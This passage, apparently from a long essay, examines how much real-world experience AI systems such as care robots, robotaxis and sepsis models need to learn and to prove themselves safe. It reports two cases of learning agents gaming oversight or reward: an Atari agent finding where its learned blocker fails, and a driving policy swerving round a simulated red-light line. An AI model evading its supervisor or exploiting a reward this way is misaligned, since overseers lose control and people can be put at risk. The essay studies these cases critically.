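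All of this requires the system to recognise an unfamiliar situation and wait for an answer. A robot can do that before it starts a lift, but halfway through it has to keep holding the woman while somebody comes to the screen.

### The labour of human takeover

If a system can't reliably tell when it needs help, a person has to watch it and take over when necessary. When mistakes are rare, this takes many hours of watching for each accident prevented. Suppose a robot makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 lifts and each lift takes two minutes. Someone must watch for an average of 333 hours, or about eight working weeks, to prevent one accident.

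In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to reduce this labour. A person watched a system learn to play Atari video games for about four hours and blocked every action that would have led to a catastrophe, such as shooting its own defences in Space Invaders. The team then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking.

This worked when catastrophes were easy to recognise. In Road Runner, where they were more complicated, the blocking program prevented many but not all of them, and the learning system found situations in which the program failed. A system that gets more reward by evading its supervisor will tend to learn how to do so, even if nobody intended it to.

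The team also worked out how the labour grows. The time needed is roughly

(time to watch one attempt) × (dangerous examples needed) ÷ (share of attempts that are dangerous).

If the blocker for the lifting robot needs 100 examples of dangerous lifts, a person has to watch a million lifts. At two minutes each, that is about 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 years of full-time work. Each example also takes longer to collect as the robot improves, because a robot that is ten times safer makes dangerous lifts one-tenth as often. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method wouldn't scale to harder problems without changes.

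Supervising robots costs less when they ask for help than when someone has to watch them, because one person can answer questions from many robots. The cost of supervision therefore depends mainly on how well a system can detect when a task is beyond its abilities. A care home that has to pay one carer to watch each robot saves no labour, and it will probably stop the trial before the robot has learned much.

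### Health coaching by phone

Some systems already learn from real people within fixed limits. In HeartSteps, a project led by Predrag Klasnja and Susan Murphy, a phone app could suggest a short walk up to five times a day. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) describes the learning algorithm for the app's second version. The algorithm estimated whether a suggestion would help the user at that moment, then decided at random whether to send it, with a higher probability if it seemed useful. It also tracked how many suggestions the user had recently received, because people tire of them.

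The Oralytics algorithm applied the same idea to toothbrushing. Trella, Zhang and colleagues reported on its clinical trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). About 80 dental patients used electric toothbrushes that recorded their brushing. Twice a day for 70 days, the algorithm decided whether to send each patient an encouraging message. The probability of sending a message stayed between 20 and 80 per cent, however useful the message looked.

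Because of those bounds, the algorithm can't abandon an option after a run of bad luck, the way the cautious robot in the bedside example did. Over 140 decisions, each patient could expect at least 28 messages and at least 28 decisions without one, so the algorithm kept getting data on both options.

They also remove two of the problems that make hospital records hard to learn from. The algorithm records the exact probability of each choice it makes, and no unrecorded impression can affect that choice. Since neither option has a probability below 20 per cent, no single decision's importance weight can exceed five. The weights still multiply over many decisions, so off-policy evaluation works best for effects that appear quickly, such as whether someone brushes that evening.

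Here the fourth view works as its supporters hope, because an unnecessary message about brushing does almost no harm. If a lifting robot had the same lower bound, then on at least one lift in five it would have to use the method that looks worse, including when lifting a woman it had already dropped that way.

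## How much real experience rare harms demand

The developers of a brushing app can let it learn while people use it, but a care home that wants to leave a lifting robot unsupervised needs to know how often the robot will injure someone. The four views disagree about whether people can safely gather enough real trials to find out. Part of the answer is arithmetic that applies however the robot learns.

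### The rule of three

Suppose a robot injures someone in a fraction p of its lifts, and the result of one lift doesn't affect the next. The chance of n lifts in a row without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. A dangerous robot can have a lucky run, so statisticians ask how high p could be before a clean run of that length becomes implausible. The usual cut-off is a chance of 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

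When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a harm, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

If the care home wants to rule out more than one injury in 10,000 assisted stands, it needs about 30,000 clean ones. At 20 a day, that is 1,500 robot-days, which means just over four years for one robot or a month for 50. Any injury during the test raises the number:

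| Injuries during the test | Assisted stands needed | Robot-days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 2,370 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3,150 |
| 3 | 77,500 | 3,880 |

Even a robot that is safe enough can fail this test. One that injures a person once in 100,000 stands is ten times safer than the home requires, but it still has about a one in four chance of injuring someone within 30,000 stands. A robot exactly at the limit would injure three people on average in those 30,000 stands. The home therefore can't responsibly start the test with a robot it knows nothing about.

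The rule also assumes the trials are alike. If 30 residents each stand up 1,000 times without injury, the home has learned a lot about those 30 people. But it has only 30 trials of whether the robot is safe for a new resident, so the robot could still be dangerous for up to about 10 per cent of people.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, does the same calculation for self-driving cars. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher. According to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, the US rate in 2024 was 1.19, which lowers the requirement to about 252 million miles.

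Showing that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers takes far more driving, because the number of deaths over any distance varies by chance and the improvement has to stand out from that variation. Kalra and Paddock give the distance as

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ is the fleet's true rate. For 95 per cent confidence z₁ is 1.645, and for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement z₂ is 0.842. If the fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers, n is about 11 billion miles. The difference between the rates is squared, so a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion.

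| What the fleet must show | Miles needed for deaths | For reported injuries | For reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy hardly matters for a 20 per cent reduction in deaths, since 11 billion miles would include about 99 deaths, but it matters a great deal for a large reduction. For an 80 per cent reduction, the formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

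Kalra and Paddock also calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 400 years to cover 8.8 billion miles. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers in December 2025, questions the choice of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would take 14 years. That is a fair criticism of the time estimate, but the number of miles required stays the same, and a larger fleet exposes more people to risk before anyone knows how safe it is.

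### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up from 220.6 million three months earlier. They drove 50.7 million miles in that quarter, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would drive in a year.

Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the crash reductions it publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its own crash rates, and they assume no uncertainty in the human benchmark.

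| Outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 per cent | 79 to 85 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 per cent | 77 to 85 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95 per cent | 85 to 99 |

Three crashes are enough for a firm conclusion in the last row because the difference is so large. But the count may be slightly low because Waymo relies on police reports for this category and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report.

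Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It has now driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, which assumed no deaths, but there has been at least one. *Data*, a 2026 news article on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes one listed in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit the motorcyclist and drove off. With one fatal crash, the upper bound is 4.74/n instead of 3/n, or about 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the national death rate of 1.19.

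However, the national rate is a poor comparison because it includes freeways and country roads, and because it counts deaths, whereas Waymo counts vehicles in crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicles in a fatal crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, provides a better benchmark. In the cities where Waymo operated, excluding freeways, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles.

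Waymo meets that standard with one fatal crash. A second would raise its upper bound to 2.3, and it would narrowly fail. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars up to the end of 2024, but the two sources don't cover the first five months of 2025 or June 2026. One more fatal crash could therefore change the conclusion about deaths, even if Waymo's car did nothing to cause it.

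### Independent checks and the choice of benchmark

David Zipper argued in Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) that we still don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the effect is very large and the data are public. The journalist Timothy Lee told The Argument that Waymo wasn't withholding any obvious crash statistics, but he agreed that it would be better if outsiders did some of the analysis.

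In July 2026 IIHS published such an analysis. Driverless-car companies have had to report much smaller collisions than people usually report to the police, so Teoh and colleagues read descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below the human one (95 per cent interval 60 to 75 per cent). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the rate was 81 per cent lower (68 to 89 per cent).

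Researchers found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles of Waymo driving, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. A fleet exactly as deadly as humans would average 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none about a third of the time.

Counting insurance claims avoids the problem of deciding what counts as a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo cars. Bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for all human drivers and 90 per cent lower than for people driving the latest cars, so the reduction is not simply due to comparing new cars with old ones.

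By these methods, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the size of the difference depends on the benchmark. Waymo estimates that human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues used police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco by the company's own method, and 76 per cent fewer by Teoh and colleagues' method. The reduction is only 35 per cent for all the San Francisco crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged worth reporting.

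Teoh and colleagues also point out that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Waymo answers that its reduction in airbag deployments is about as large, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Road type is a harder problem, because nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes, and there are no mileage figures by speed limit to correct for this.

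Others object to comparing Waymo with an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman would rather compare it with a "careful and competent" driver, who slows down outside a chaotic school. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes simulated crashes in which its system consistently did better than a model of an unimpaired driver who never looks away from the danger. A stricter standard also takes longer to meet. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, a fleet needs twice as many miles without a death to show that it matches them.

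### Proving that a system is safe and learning to be safe

These distances don't measure how much experience a car needs to learn to drive well. Proving that serious harm is rare takes many trials in which nothing happens, and the car may learn very little from them. Learning depends on finding mistakes, and one late stop behind a delivery van may be enough to expose a fault. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handled construction sites. *Data* reports that federal records showed no Waymo crash connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company evidently didn't need a crash there to find the problem.

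Scott Alexander may be right that later systems will need far fewer trials to learn, but under the rule of three, it would take just as many trials to show that they are safe. A robot that learned to lift people perfectly in an afternoon would still need to help people stand 30,000 times without an injury before the count alone could show that it injures fewer than one person in 10,000.

We don't ask this of a teenager, who gets her licence after a short test. The examiner doesn't know her crash rate, but insurers know how often new drivers crash, because millions of them have driven billions of miles, and she probably resembles them. A new kind of robot has no such group to be compared with. Even if restricting trials doesn't slow learning much, it therefore delays the proof that would justify wider use, which is a slightly different claim from the one Narayanan and Kapoor made.

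### What a software update does to old evidence

A developer can assume that each new version of its software behaves much like the last, but a change that makes a car smoother at junctions may also make it slower to notice a cyclist. Waymo's safety record combines all its software versions, because dividing the miles among them would leave too few to assess each one. Such pooling is common in road-safety research, and because Waymo has grown fast, most of its miles are recent.

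If nobody were willing to assume that a new version drives much like the last, the count of miles would restart at zero with every version. Waymo's whole fleet was driving about 17 million miles a month in the spring of 2026. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo at its past rate would have 11. One month is therefore enough to show that a new version still injures far fewer people than human drivers do. But a month without a death shows only that the death rate is below about 18 per 100 million miles, which is 15 times the national rate.

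It is even harder to tell whether a new version is worse than the one before. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, Waymo would need about 277 million miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent increase in injury crashes. That is more than its driverless cars have driven in total. Four such increases in a row would double the injury rate, and Waymo might not detect any one of them from its crash count.

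This is a particular problem for the view that systems can learn on the job. A robot that updates its policy after every lift never has a fixed policy to test. Its developer could update it in batches and keep each version unchanged while collecting evidence, but then the robot would learn more slowly.

### Near misses

Counting an event more common than the harm itself can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose that for every resident a lifting robot injures, there are 100 near-falls, in which a resident loses their balance but recovers. A limit of one injury in 10,000 stands then corresponds to one near-fall in 100. The home can rule out a higher rate with 300 stands without a near-fall, which takes 15 robot-days instead of 1,500.

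The saving depends entirely on the ratio of near-falls to injuries, and a ratio measured with human carers may be wrong for a robot. A carer who feels a woman slipping can catch her or lower her gently to the floor. A robot might let her slip less often but drop her when she does, in which case a low count of near-falls would make the robot seem safer than it is.

Waymo's figures show how far such a ratio can shift. The benchmark for human drivers has about 7.5 airbag crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. At that ratio, Waymo's 80 airbag crashes would have meant about 11 serious ones, but Waymo recorded three. Using the ratio would have overestimated Waymo's danger. With another system, it could underestimate the danger, and nobody would know until people had been hurt.

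Near misses are much more reliable for learning than for proving safety. An engineer who sees a robot let a woman sway too far can correct the movement without knowing how often such swaying leads to a fracture.

### Deliberately concentrated danger

Developers can also skip the uneventful driving and test only the dangerous moments. The overall rate of harm is

P(harm) = the sum over all scenes of P(scene) × P(harm | scene).

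Suppose a child runs out from between parked cars once in a million miles, and the developer wants to show that the car kills fewer than one child this way in 100 million miles. The car must then fail in fewer than one such scene in 100. On public roads, the fleet would need to drive 300 million miles to encounter the scene 300 times. On a test track or in a simulator, the developer can stage it 300 times with a dummy. The developer still needs ordinary driving to measure how often the scene occurs, but that can be done without anyone getting hurt.

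In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated vehicles to choose the moment when a risky move, such as a sharp cut-in, was most likely to expose a weakness in the car under test. Most moments in traffic provide no information about crashes, so the researchers cut those from the training data and joined up the dangerous ones. They then ran a real automated car on test tracks, where it responded to the simulated traffic.

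A test like this produces far more crashes than ordinary driving, so the team corrected the result with importance sampling, the method used on the hospital records. If real drivers make a certain cut-in at one opportunity in 10,000 and the simulated ones make it at one in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. Feng and colleagues reported that their approach made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, which would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

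The correction works only if the developer knows how often real drivers make each dangerous move. If the frequency of cut-ins is off by a factor of ten, the estimated rate of crashes from cut-ins is off by the same factor. The estimate also leaves out any danger missing from the traffic model, no matter how many tests the car passes.

Old crashes are a good source of scenes, but they mostly show human mistakes. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its system in the place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Such a collection probably wouldn't have included what happened in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. According to Bloomberg, a human driver would probably have stopped,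 but the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian another 20 feet to the kerb.

### Data that would settle the question

Most driverless-car companies don't publish their mileage, and as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can calculate a crash rate without it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, so it can cover every company that files federal reports. But a company whose cars had ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix. Teoh and colleagues want the government to require companies to report mileage by month and location, separated by whether a human was supervising. IIHS president David Harkey said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

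Mileage and crashes for each software version would be even more useful, because they would show how quickly real driving makes a system safer. To test the shortcuts, a company could predict a new version's injury rate from near misses and staged scenes, publish the prediction before release, and then compare it with what happens. At their past rate, Waymo's cars would have about 34 injury crashes in the next 50 million miles, enough to check the prediction to within about a third. If such predictions kept proving accurate, regulators would have good reason to accept fewer real miles.

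Setting a safety limit for elder-care robots requires knowing how often people get hurt when a human carer helps them stand. The limit of one injury in 10,000 stands is only an example. If carers injure one person in 1,000 stands, a robot could show that it is as safe by completing 3,000 without an injury, which would take ten robots 15 days. If carers injure one in 100,000, the same test would take ten robots more than four years.

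## Whether simulated and recorded experience predicts real results

Driving provides the most evidence on whether a system's results in a simulator predict its results with people, because researchers can rebuild a real drive in a simulator and compare the two. In medicine, a policy for treating sepsis looked better than doctors when evaluated on past patient records, and its case is a warning against trusting such results too readily.

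### A driver trained entirely in simulation

The most impressive result for the third view comes from Apple. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, gives each simulated road user a map of the lanes and the positions and speeds of whatever is nearby, rather than camera images. A single network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 in each simulated world, and learns from all of them at once. This is self-play, the method AlphaZero used to learn chess.

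Each road user earns reward for reaching its destination and loses reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh acceleration. The weights vary between road users, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. The policy can't observe anyone else's weights, so it has to learn to drive safely among road users with unpredictable habits.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The run cost under $8,000, based on the team's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres. Many of the policy's harder skills, such as merging three streams of traffic without lights, appeared only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres.

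Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy, without further training, on three standard simulated benchmarks, and it beat the best specialist system on each. One benchmark, Waymax, uses scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. The policy had 187 collisions across 44,097 of these scenes. The team examined every collision and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. In nearly all the others, a simulated vehicle did something such as swerving into the car, or the scene began with a collision already happening.

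In a longer test, the policy drove an average of more than three million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The comparison favours the policy, because the same network controlled every other road user and the team had set all of them to put safety first. The test therefore measured how rarely careful copies of one driver collide. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. The researchers say they worked entirely in simulation and can't yet claim anything about real roads.

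A team at the University of Tartu wants to put such a driver in a real car in Tartu, Estonia. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), they trained policies on a map of the city, using models about a tenth the size of Apple's and far less simulated driving. On one set of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, their two models scored 30 and 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for Apple's. One avoided other vehicles and pedestrians about as well as Apple's policy, but both of the team's models often left their route, got stuck or broke traffic rules.

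Some of the failures show how a policy comes to depend on a simulator's errors. The Tartu simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and a car lost reward for crossing it. The policy sometimes moved into the oncoming lane and drove round the end of the line. This explained about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the rest arose because CARLA applies a stricter rule to cars that have already crossed the line when the light changes.

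In early experiments, the cars also took sharp bends at speeds that real tyres couldn't hold, so the team added a limit on friction. Even then, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a different simulator, until the team randomly varied how strongly each car responded to its controls during training. Moving to a real car is probably harder than moving between simulators.

Another weakness of self-play is that copies of one driver can settle on habits that work well among themselves but are incompatible with human drivers, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They address this by adding a small amount of recorded human driving, which pulls the policy towards what people do. Self-play also isn't always necessary. In six simulated evaluations, *DriveZero* (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage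 over training one car at a time among recorded and scripted traffic.

### Adding a reward to recorded driving

Waymo had combined human data with reinforcement learning several years earlier. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, a study that Levine co-wrote, used over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. They trained a policy to maximise

(expected return) + w × (average of log π(a|s) over the recorded human actions).

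The second term rises as the policy gives more probability to what the human did, and w sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy where there are plenty of recordings, but in unusual situations the return is the main guide. The reward could be very simple because imitation covered normal driving. The car lost reward only when it came within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge.

The team cut the recordings into ten-second scenes and used another network to rank them by how likely Waymo's planning software was to crash, or nearly crash, in each. A failure was any collision or departure from the road. These are the results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes:

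| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1 per cent of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded actions | 5.8 per cent | 3.6 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.2 per cent | 2.5 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Reward alone | 4.3 per cent | 5.6 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Imitation plus reward | 2.6 per cent | 2.8 per cent | 88 per cent |

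The combined method had 38 per cent fewer failures than the better imitation method in the hardest scenes. It did no better across all scenes combined, and it travelled a shorter distance, so part of its safety may have come from moving more cautiously.

All these figures come from replayed scenes, in which other road users couldn't react. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures of the combined policy and 40 of the better imitation policy. In 15 of the combined policy's failures, but only six of the imitation policy's, another vehicle ran into the car after the car had left the human driver's path. Many real drivers would have braked. The simulator therefore probably exaggerated the danger of both policies, but more for the combined policy, which drove less like the recording. This bias is a problem when comparing policies, because reinforcement learning is meant to find something better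 than the recording.

Imitation needs the help because recordings of good drivers rarely show a car recovering from a bad position. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) started two versions of a simulated car close to the edge of the road. The version trained by imitation steered too little and drifted off the road, while the one trained by self-play slowed down and returned to its lane.

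### Comparing simulated drives with real ones

Every score so far has come from a simulator. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared NVIDIA's simulator with the road. They rebuilt 138 real drives through junctions from recordings and ran the same driving policy in the simulator as on the road. For one measure, the distance to the nearest vehicle, the simulated and real values had a correlation of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

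The team used this to get more out of each real drive. Its estimate of real performance is

(average of the real drives) + β × (average of extra simulated drives − average of the simulated copies of the real drives),

where β depends on how closely the simulator tracks reality. If the real drives happened to take place in light traffic, their simulated copies will look easier than the extra simulated drives, and the second term corrects for it. With 781 extra simulated drives, the 138 real ones gave as precise an answer as 807 real drives would have given alone.

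With unlimited simulation, a correlation of ρ reduces the number of real drives needed to 1 − ρ² of the original number. A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts it to 19 per cent, but a correlation of 0.5 cuts it only to 75 per cent. Luo and colleagues also tested a four-legged walking robot, measuring how far its speed differed from the commanded speed. The correlation was 0.07, so the simulator barely reduced the number of real tests needed. The correlation rose to 0.62 after they used 50 of their 200 paired tests to learn how the simulator's errors depended on the command. A lifting robot may be more like the walking robot than the car, since its success also depends on contact forces.

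Even the driving result of 0.995 applies only narrowly. The simulator rebuilt scenes that the policy had already driven through and then ran the same policy again, so a close match isn't surprising. Developers usually want to know how a changed policy will behave, which Luo and colleagues leave to future work. They also measured averages, and a simulator could predict the average gap between vehicles almost perfectly but still be wrong about the rare scene in which somebody dies. They say that such cases need separate tests.

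Recordings without a simulator can be a much worse guide. A common test compares the path a policy plans with the path the human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found no correlation between the average distance between the two paths and how well the policy drove a simulated car, although it compared only seven methods. It also describes earlier work in which a small network got one of the best scores on such a test using only the car's own speed and acceleration. The network received no information about the road, so it could not have responded to an obstacle.

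Better measures can help predict real results. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared several measures with the results of real drives and found that one of the best predictors was an error score that accounts for the policy's uncertainty.

Research on the gap between simulation and reality has mostly tried to narrow it, and has paid less attention to whether narrowing it changes test results. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, only three measured sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. A more realistic image may have no effect on how the car drives, whereas a slight timing error can decide whether it stops before a crossing. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) claims to have moved a simulator-trained policy to a full-size car with no real-world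 training, but it describes real-world use of such policies as limited.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo has more simulated experience than almost anyone, and its cars have a low crash rate. But in 2025 they began driving past stopped school buses. In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped, because children may be crossing.

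Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. Its software had long included a feature that moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The feature had not caused this fault before it used the new predictions.

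Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when the new version was already in wide use. The regulator opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo finished installing a correction on 17 November and later recalled 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions. The school district in Austin counted 19 illegal passes. According to The Robot Report, one happened just after a student crossed in front of the car.

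The filing doesn't describe the tests before the August release, so it isn't clear whether Waymo's simulator lacked the right scene or simulated it wrongly, but the tests didn't stop the release. A stopped school bus is a common scene that looks much the same every weekday, and the rule is simple. An engineer could have written the test in advance, but only if they had suspected that a change to predictions would affect a feature for giving way.

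The problem continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. A simulator that tests only the driving software would miss this failure, because the remote worker made the mistake.

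Two more recalls followed within months. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a faster road but not stop. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's simulator can generate a tornado, so it can presumably generate a flooded lane. Knowing which scenes to test and what the car should do in them is harder, and developers still learn some of this from driving on real roads.

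These cases are evidence against relying on simulation alone, but not against using it. Waymo found and corrected the school-bus fault before anyone was hurt, and its overall record suggests that its simulated tests have some value.

### Sepsis treatment learned from records

Unlike Waymo, which can compare its simulator with the road every day, the developers of the AI Clinician had only old hospital records with which to train and judge their system. Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues at Imperial College London published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. It recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Doctors need help choosing these doses. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40 per cent of hospital patients with septic shock die, and specialists still disagree about how to balance the two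 treatments.

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the developers trained the system on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks and, for each block, assigned the patient to one of 750 states, which grouped patients with similar measurements. They then used reinforcement learning to find which doses led to the best results from each state.

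The developers tested the policy on records they hadn't used for training. Patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones were less likely to die. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* cites this as a sign that such systems can exceed a clinician's lifetime experience "by many-fold". But the doctors had chosen every dose without the system's advice, and their reasons for those choices could explain the whole difference in deaths.

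Suppose a drug has no effect at all. Of 1,000 patients in the same recorded state, 800 are moderately ill and 10 per cent of them die, while 200 are very ill and half of them die. Doctors can tell the two groups apart at the bedside, but the records can't. They give a low dose to 90 per cent of the moderately ill patients and a high dose to 90 per cent of the very ill ones. Now suppose a policy recommends the low dose for everybody:

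| Treatment | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the policy | 740 | 82 | 11 per cent |
| Differs from the policy | 260 | 98 | 38 per cent |

The policy seems to cut the death rate by more than two thirds, even though the dose has no effect on any patient. Data from a larger hospital would produce the same wrong estimate with a narrower margin of error.

The other problem is that the records contain few examples of many treatments. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, which studied the same two treatments, sorted the doses into 25 combinations and found that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85 per cent of the time. If the AI Clinician's patients had 13 four-hour blocks each, as in Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, there were about 222,000 decisions, or 296 for each of the 750 states. At that rate, only about 44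 of the 296 would include a vasopressor, or about two for each of the 20 combinations that contain one if they were spread evenly. The real decisions cluster in the sicker states, so some combinations have many more and others have none, and a treatment can look best by chance.

In 2019 Gottesman and colleagues and a separate group led by Russell Jeter criticised this kind of evidence. They argued that the apparent gain could come from confounding, meaning unrecorded differences between patients like those in the example, and from the small number of patients whose treatment matched the policy. These criticisms show that the AI Clinician's records can't establish that its advice is good, but they don't show that the advice is bad.

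Later work has tested whether doctors respond to the system's advice. The study of recommendations with explanations used 24 patient scenarios, some chosen because the system's doses differed from what doctors had given. Such an experiment can measure whether advice changes what doctors prescribe, but not whether it affects survival. Another team trained a separate policy for fluids and also found that patients treated close to its recommendations died least often. An editorial, *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine*, judged that its clinical value was limited because nobody had tested it on new patients.

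### Insulin dosing

In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal tests of insulin pump controllers. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and a controller can adjust the pump according to readings from a glucose sensor. Developers used to test new controllers on animals first because too much insulin can cause a coma or death. The simulator uses equations for how glucose passes from a meal into the blood and how insulin removes it, with different settings for 300 simulated people. A controller that does well in the simulator can proceed to a closely supervised human trial, which the simulator doesn't replace.

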